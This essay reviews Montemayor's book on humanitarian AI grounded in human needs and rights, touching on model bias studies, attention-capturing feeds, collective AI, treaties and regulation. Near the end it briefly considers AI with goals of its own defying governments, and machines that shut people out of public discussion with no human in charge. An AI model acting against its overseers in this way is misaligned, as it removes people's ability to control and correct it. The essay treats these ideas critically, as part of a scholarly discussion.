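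Comparing needs helps in some cases. In an epidemic, staying at home for two weeks only delays someone's travel, while the infection can kill. But this comparison depends on how urgent each need is and how permanent the loss would be, and Montemayor's ranking doesn't measure either. The ICCPR already contains more useful rules. It lets governments restrict expression where necessary to protect other people's rights, but allows no exception to the ban on torture, even in an emergency.

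Language models already favor some rights over others. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the 1948 UN statement on which both Covenants build. They tested eleven models on the scenarios in eight languages. All the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. Most also accepted limits more readily in Chinese or Hindi than in English. When the researchers told the models to defend government authority, Google's Gemma 3 27B went from leaning against the limits to endorsing nearly all of them, while Claude Sonnet 4 still leaned against them.

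Newer models may behave differently. The division between the two families of rights also doesn't explain everything, because the models were most willing to limit education, property and freedom of movement, and the last two count as civil and political rights. Still, Montemayor thinks dignity requires the rights in both Covenants, so a developer who agreed with him would have to look for this bias and correct it.

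People who know the Declaration well don't always agree on what violates it either. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), two of the researchers judged whether each of 150 model answers violated any of the Declaration's articles, and they agreed 88% of the time.

Prabhakaran and colleagues, who include Gabriel, claim less for human rights than Montemayor does, which makes their case stronger. They think that rights cover a limited set of especially important claims, so respecting them is necessary for ethical AI but not sufficient. They also value rights as a shared vocabulary that people harmed by a system can use to bring complaints to its builders. Neither point depends on a theory of needs. Montemayor's theory could help with threats that the treaties' drafters didn't foresee. Neither Covenant mentions a chatbot that keeps a lonely man talking and away from his family, for example, but we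 can easily say which of his needs are unmet.

### Moyn's doubts

The historian Samuel Moyn doubts that human rights can do as much as their supporters hope. In *The Last Utopia* (2010) he argues that they became a popular cause in the 1970s, when other utopias were failing and people wanted a moral cause that stood above politics. Their neutrality helped them spread, but it became a burden once people expected them to provide a program for a better world, because anyone with such a program has to take sides. Moyn writes that if human rights stand for a few core values, "they cannot be all things to all people".

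Montemayor accepts much of this history but thinks it doesn't affect his argument. The link between rights and needs is conceptual, he says, however recently the idea of human rights caught on. He even insists that rights can be all things to all people, if we understand them as protecting agential and transcendental needs. An idea can be sound whatever made it popular, but Moyn is warning about what happens when people try to turn the idea into a program. People who agree that everyone needs health care and education still disagree about how much of each to provide, who should pay and what the schools should teach, and calling these things needs wouldn't end those disagreements.

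Prabhakaran and colleagues also discuss Moyn, and concede that the language of rights may not capture everything that matters, including some questions about distributive justice. They then address the charge that human rights are a form of neo-imperialism. They admit that Western governments have sometimes used human rights for political ends, but reply that anti-colonial movements have also used them to resist outside interference, and that people from the global South helped build the institutions that enforce them. This history is better evidence of wide appeal than Montemayor's argument from shared needs, because these people claimed the rights for themselves.

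## What humanitarian AI asks of developers and institutions

Montemayor wants AI to benefit even people who will never pay for it, and he thinks everyone should have access to the knowledge it produces. He wants developers to build respect for human rights into the "interface" between people and AI from the start, before they copy the habits of today's internet companies. He also wants international rules, because he doesn't trust any single company or country to write them.

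In an AITEC Podcast episode recorded after the book came out, Montemayor criticizes what he calls a "clientist" approach, in which a company makes its product safe only for its own clients. Such a company might make sure that a diagnostic program never misleads the hospitals that license it, but it would have no reason to ask what happens in countries where no hospital can afford the license.

Montemayor also sees dangers in national control. In the United States, he says, companies do what they want and treat European fines as an affordable expense. At the other extreme, a government may plan the whole industry around its domestic interests. In the book, he calls nonbinding international guidelines a good beginning but thinks they depend too much on political agendas. On the AITEC Podcast, he says that an international framework must be enforceable and that "we don't have that yet".

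Montemayor leaves out most of what an engineer or a legislator would need to carry out his proposal. He gives no training method and no test that a system could fail, and he names no body to enforce the rules. He is fairly open about this, calling it a sketch that he hopes will start a discussion. When the podcast's hosts asked whether governments should take over AI development from companies, he answered that it can't depend on a few companies or a few governments, which doesn't settle who should be in charge. The roboticist Antonio Chella wrote an endorsement, which booksellers print with Montemayor's book, that calls it urgent and original and praises its basis in attention.

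### Surveillance and attention

Montemayor's sense of urgency comes largely from what has happened to the internet. He relies on Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), which describes how companies treat people's experience as free raw material for the predictions they sell.

Montemayor thinks these companies change people's behavior by exploiting their attention. Much of what people see online is about positional goods, the economist Fred Hirsch's term for things whose value depends on how they compare with what other people have, such as the right car or the right looks. It is hard to have enough of these goods because other people keep getting more. Montemayor says companies have made our attention addicted to them, at the expense of our needs for care and for purposes of our own. He also objects that surveillance invades privacy, damages public debate and concentrates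 knowledge among companies and governments.

Montemayor's theory of attention is most useful here. If attention is the capacity people use to run their own lives, a company that captures it takes more than their time. But Montemayor exaggerates when he compares users to lab rats and says that only the companies benefit. A migrant worker who talks to her children every night on a free video call gets something she badly needs from a company that may be watching her. Her need for the calls makes her problem worse, since she can't escape any surveillance without giving them up.

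Holding someone's attention isn't always wrong. A good novel can keep a reader up until three in the morning, but it does end. On Montemayor's account, healthy attention also stops a search once it has found what the person needs, and a company can design a feed with no good place to stop.

### A feed that keeps a nurse awake

Suppose a company runs a free video feed and tunes it to maximize viewing time. Dana, a nurse, opens it at eleven at night to see whether her sister has posted anything. The software puts forty other videos first because Dana has watched longer when her sister's post came late. She falls asleep at one and gets up at six.

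If the company aims to satisfy preferences, what it should do depends on which of Dana's preferences count. At midnight she seems to want another video, but in the morning she wishes she had gone to bed. A crude system would follow her clicks and change nothing. The kind of system Stuart Russell has in mind should learn from her regret and help her stop when she meant to. But if she got used to staying up and stopped regretting it, this standard would give the company little reason to change the feed.

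A company that wanted to maximize total utility would add up the effects on everyone. Say ten million people use the feed, and the tuning makes the evening slightly more enjoyable for nine million of them and ruins the sleep of the other million. If the small pleasures outweigh the lost sleep, the company should keep the tuning. But the total must also include harm to people who never open the app, such as a patient who gets the wrong dose from a tired nurse, so the harms could easily outweigh the pleasures. Either way, the company treats Dana's sleep as something it may trade for other people's enjoyment.

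A standard based on needs and rights should forbid that trade. Dana needs sleep and control over what she attends to, even if the other nine million are enjoying themselves. The ICESCR's right to health and the ICCPR's right to privacy also support her claim. The company would have to show Dana her sister's post when she asked for it, give the feed an end, and stop using records of her weak moments to keep her watching. It would owe the same to users in poor countries, even if it earned almost nothing from them.

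Montemayor divides moral questions among different theories and leaves biological needs, such as sleep, to utilitarian reasoning. Taken literally, this would let the company trade away Dana's sleep, and he could object only to her loss of control. He would do better to drop the division and rely on her right to health.

The company should give people control over the feed rather than impose a curfew. A retired man who stays up all night watching old football matches because he loves them is using his freedom, and a feed that shut down at midnight would take some of it away. To test whether people have control, the company could ask them early in the evening how long they want to watch, then compare their answers with how long they actually watch. A large gap would suggest that the feed was overriding their plans, though some of them might have changed their minds.

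### Collective AI and the interface

Montemayor doubts that a personal assistant, such as one that loyally manages Dana's feed for her, is the right model for advanced AI, because a machine that serves one selfish owner at a time will make selfishness more effective. In chapter 6 he considers collective AI, which would resemble a large institution such as NASA or a bank. It would gather information from many sources and have goals that don't belong to any single person. The law could hold it responsible much as it does a corporation.

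Montemayor traces the idea to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who in 1950 described armies and corporations as machines of flesh and blood. The computer scientist Daniel Hillis developed Wiener's idea and imagines four futures: AI serves nation-states, serves corporations, pursues its own interests, or works for humanity as a whole. Montemayor hopes for the last of these.

Montemayor's reason for expecting collective AI to be benevolent is weak. He suggests that the influence of collective agents on markets, legal systems and communities of knowledge guarantees a minimum of altruism. Tobacco companies had plenty of influence on all three, and they used it to hide what cigarettes do to people. Collectives are more likely to serve the public when outsiders can inspect them, sue them and replace their leaders, and a collective AI would need similar supervision.

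Supervision requires people to understand what the system is doing, which is part of what Montemayor means by an interface. He fears an "intelligence jet lag", in which machines work so fast and so differently from us that institutions become more intelligent while individuals know no more than before. To prevent this, people must be able to get a justification for the machine's conclusions and have a say in which questions it pursues. People and the machine must also understand what each other means.

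Montemayor uses mathematics to illustrate the problem of justification. The philosopher Ian Hacking distinguishes "Cartesian" proofs, which a mathematician can grasp all at once, from "Leibnizian" proofs, which can be checked mechanically. Montemayor argues that without an interface, people must either reject a machine's proof or accept it without understanding how it reached its conclusion. Either way, he thinks, a real expansion of knowledge seems impossible.

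This is too pessimistic about mathematics. If a small program that people have inspected verifies every line of a long proof, they know the theorem is true, even if nobody yet understands why. Mathematicians can work on the understanding afterward. But few decisions outside mathematics can be checked this way. If a collective AI advised a government to close half its rural clinics, nobody could verify the advice line by line, and the villagers would need reasons they could dispute.

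The choice of questions also matters. Montemayor imagines that someone asks a collective AI to fix global warming, and it eliminates much of the industry that people depend on. He wants human needs to constrain what such systems pursue, although he admits that they might produce knowledge more efficiently without this constraint.

A realistic demand for shared access to knowledge is that anyone can use what AI discovers and find out who has checked it and how. Shared access can't require everyone to understand everything. Montemayor discusses Hilary Putnam's point that speakers rely on experts even for the meanings of their own words. Most people who talk about gold couldn't tell it from a good imitation, and this does them no harm as long as someone trustworthy can.

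### The claim that AI is inevitable

In chapter 7, Montemayor distinguishes two arguments for going ahead with AI despite these problems. The argument from rational necessity is that intelligence ought to keep developing and that we shouldn't hold it back just because we are human. The argument from pragmatic necessity is only that regulating AI is impossible in practice, whether or not AI is good. For this second argument he draws on Russell, who gives three obstacles to a ban: AI is expected to create enormous wealth, researchers don't know in advance which equation will lead to a breakthrough, and most of them are working on useful tools when they make one.

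Montemayor answers the argument from rational necessity by saying that people have moral and emotional needs as well as a need for knowledge, and that these needs can conflict. He adds that people may not share in the progress at all unless someone solves the interface problems.

Montemayor answers the appeal to pragmatic necessity with historical examples. People who ran the slave trade and the concentration camps also thought of themselves as just doing their jobs. Eugenics, which promised better health and control over human biology, once seemed similarly inevitable, and it led to terrible racial policies. The scientists of the Manhattan Project knew that nuclear technology was dangerous. Montemayor quotes Friedrich Dürrenmatt's play *The Physicists*, in which a character called Einstein says he loves humanity, but that the atom bomb was built on his recommendation. Montemayor concludes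 that we should approach AI with the extreme caution that the international community applied to eugenics and nuclear weapons, even if this slows AI's development.

These examples show that inevitability is a poor excuse for doing wrong, but they don't show that anyone could slow AI down. Giving up forced sterilization doesn't put a country behind its rivals, but a country may worry that giving up AI would. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Scientists' misgivings didn't prevent the bomb, but treaties and inspections have helped to keep most countries from building one. However, copies of software are much harder for inspectors to look for than enrichment plants.

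Montemayor could have answered Russell's second obstacle more directly. It is hard to decide what research to ban if nobody knows which equation will lead to a breakthrough, but that is no reason to leave existing products unregulated. A government could require Dana's feed to have an end, for example, without predicting the future of AI.

### Treaties, companies and enforcement

Most states have ratified the two Covenants, as Montemayor points out, but the United States and China, which matter most for AI, have each not ratified one of them. The UN refugee agency's list, *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (2024), shows that the United States is not a party to that treaty. China joined it in 2001, but it signed the ICCPR in 1998 and had still not ratified it twenty years later, according to the United Nations' *Tables for UN Compilation on China* (2018). Human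 Rights Watch's *China* (2013) explains that without ratification, the Chinese government is not fully bound by the ICCPR. This is a serious gap because Montemayor's proposal depends on both Covenants.

Ratification doesn't guarantee good behavior either. The UNHCR list includes North Korea, which has been a party to the ICESCR since 1981.

Even where a state has ratified both treaties, they bind the state and not companies directly. The preamble of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* says that individuals also have a responsibility to strive for the observance of these rights, but this gives Dana no way to sue the company that runs her feed.

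Prabhakaran and colleagues turn to the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these, companies should identify the risks their products pose to people's rights, and prevent or reduce them. This takes an informed effort to find out what the technology will do, not just good intentions. An engineer could start on that right away, for instance by studying how the feed affects people who work shifts. But the Principles are not a treaty, so a company doesn't break international law by ignoring them.

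Montemayor would like to rely less on states. He says that their structures are becoming outdated and might become a major obstacle to ethical AI. Yet he also says that the Covenants have authority because sovereign states agreed to them. States also run most of the courts that could make a company comply. Governments would have to give an international framework the power to enforce its rules, and he doesn't explain why the ones with the most powerful AI industries would do so.

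Some of what Montemayor wants already exists. In 2024 the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy to countries in and outside Europe. The treaty lets governments choose how to deal with private companies and exempts national security, so it is weakest on the corporate and military secrecy that worries him. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems that are likely to cause significant harm, though a court might not consider the harm to a tired nurse significant enough for the ban to apply.

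Companies have also drawn on human rights. In 2023 Anthropic published a "constitution" for training its model Claude, with some principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Montemayor could welcome those principles but would object that a company chose them and can change them.

### Can a machine be an ally of care?

In chapter 8, Montemayor writes that we must turn AI into "allies of care". This is surprising, as is his hope for a counterweight to authoritarian governments, because he thinks that machines can't feel concern and that a truly autonomous one would be out of our control. In chapter 5, he also says that a machine that merely simulates morality shouldn't make decisions that require moral appreciation.

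A good ambulance service takes care of people even when the dispatcher is bored. An AI system could take care of people in this sense, without feeling anything, if its designers made it respond reliably to their needs.

It is harder to see how AI could be a check on governments. A system that does what its owner wants can't check a government that owns it. To defy a government, it would need goals of its own, and citizens would have to hope that a machine with no sympathy for them kept acting in their interest. Montemayor recognizes the danger elsewhere. In chapter 6 he imagines truth-seeking machines that shut people out of public discussion for spreading falsehoods, with no human in charge. In chapter 7 he imagines collective AI administering law and peacekeeping across the world, calls the arrangement "Orwellian", and asks whether we really want it.

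Hillis's hopeful scenario offers a better way to limit the power of governments. He wants AI to give individuals the knowledge and processing power that only corporations and states have now. A journalist could use it to search two hundred thousand pages of government contracts and find those awarded to a minister's brother. The software could do this without feelings or autonomy, as long as the journalist could afford it and the minister couldn't switch it off.
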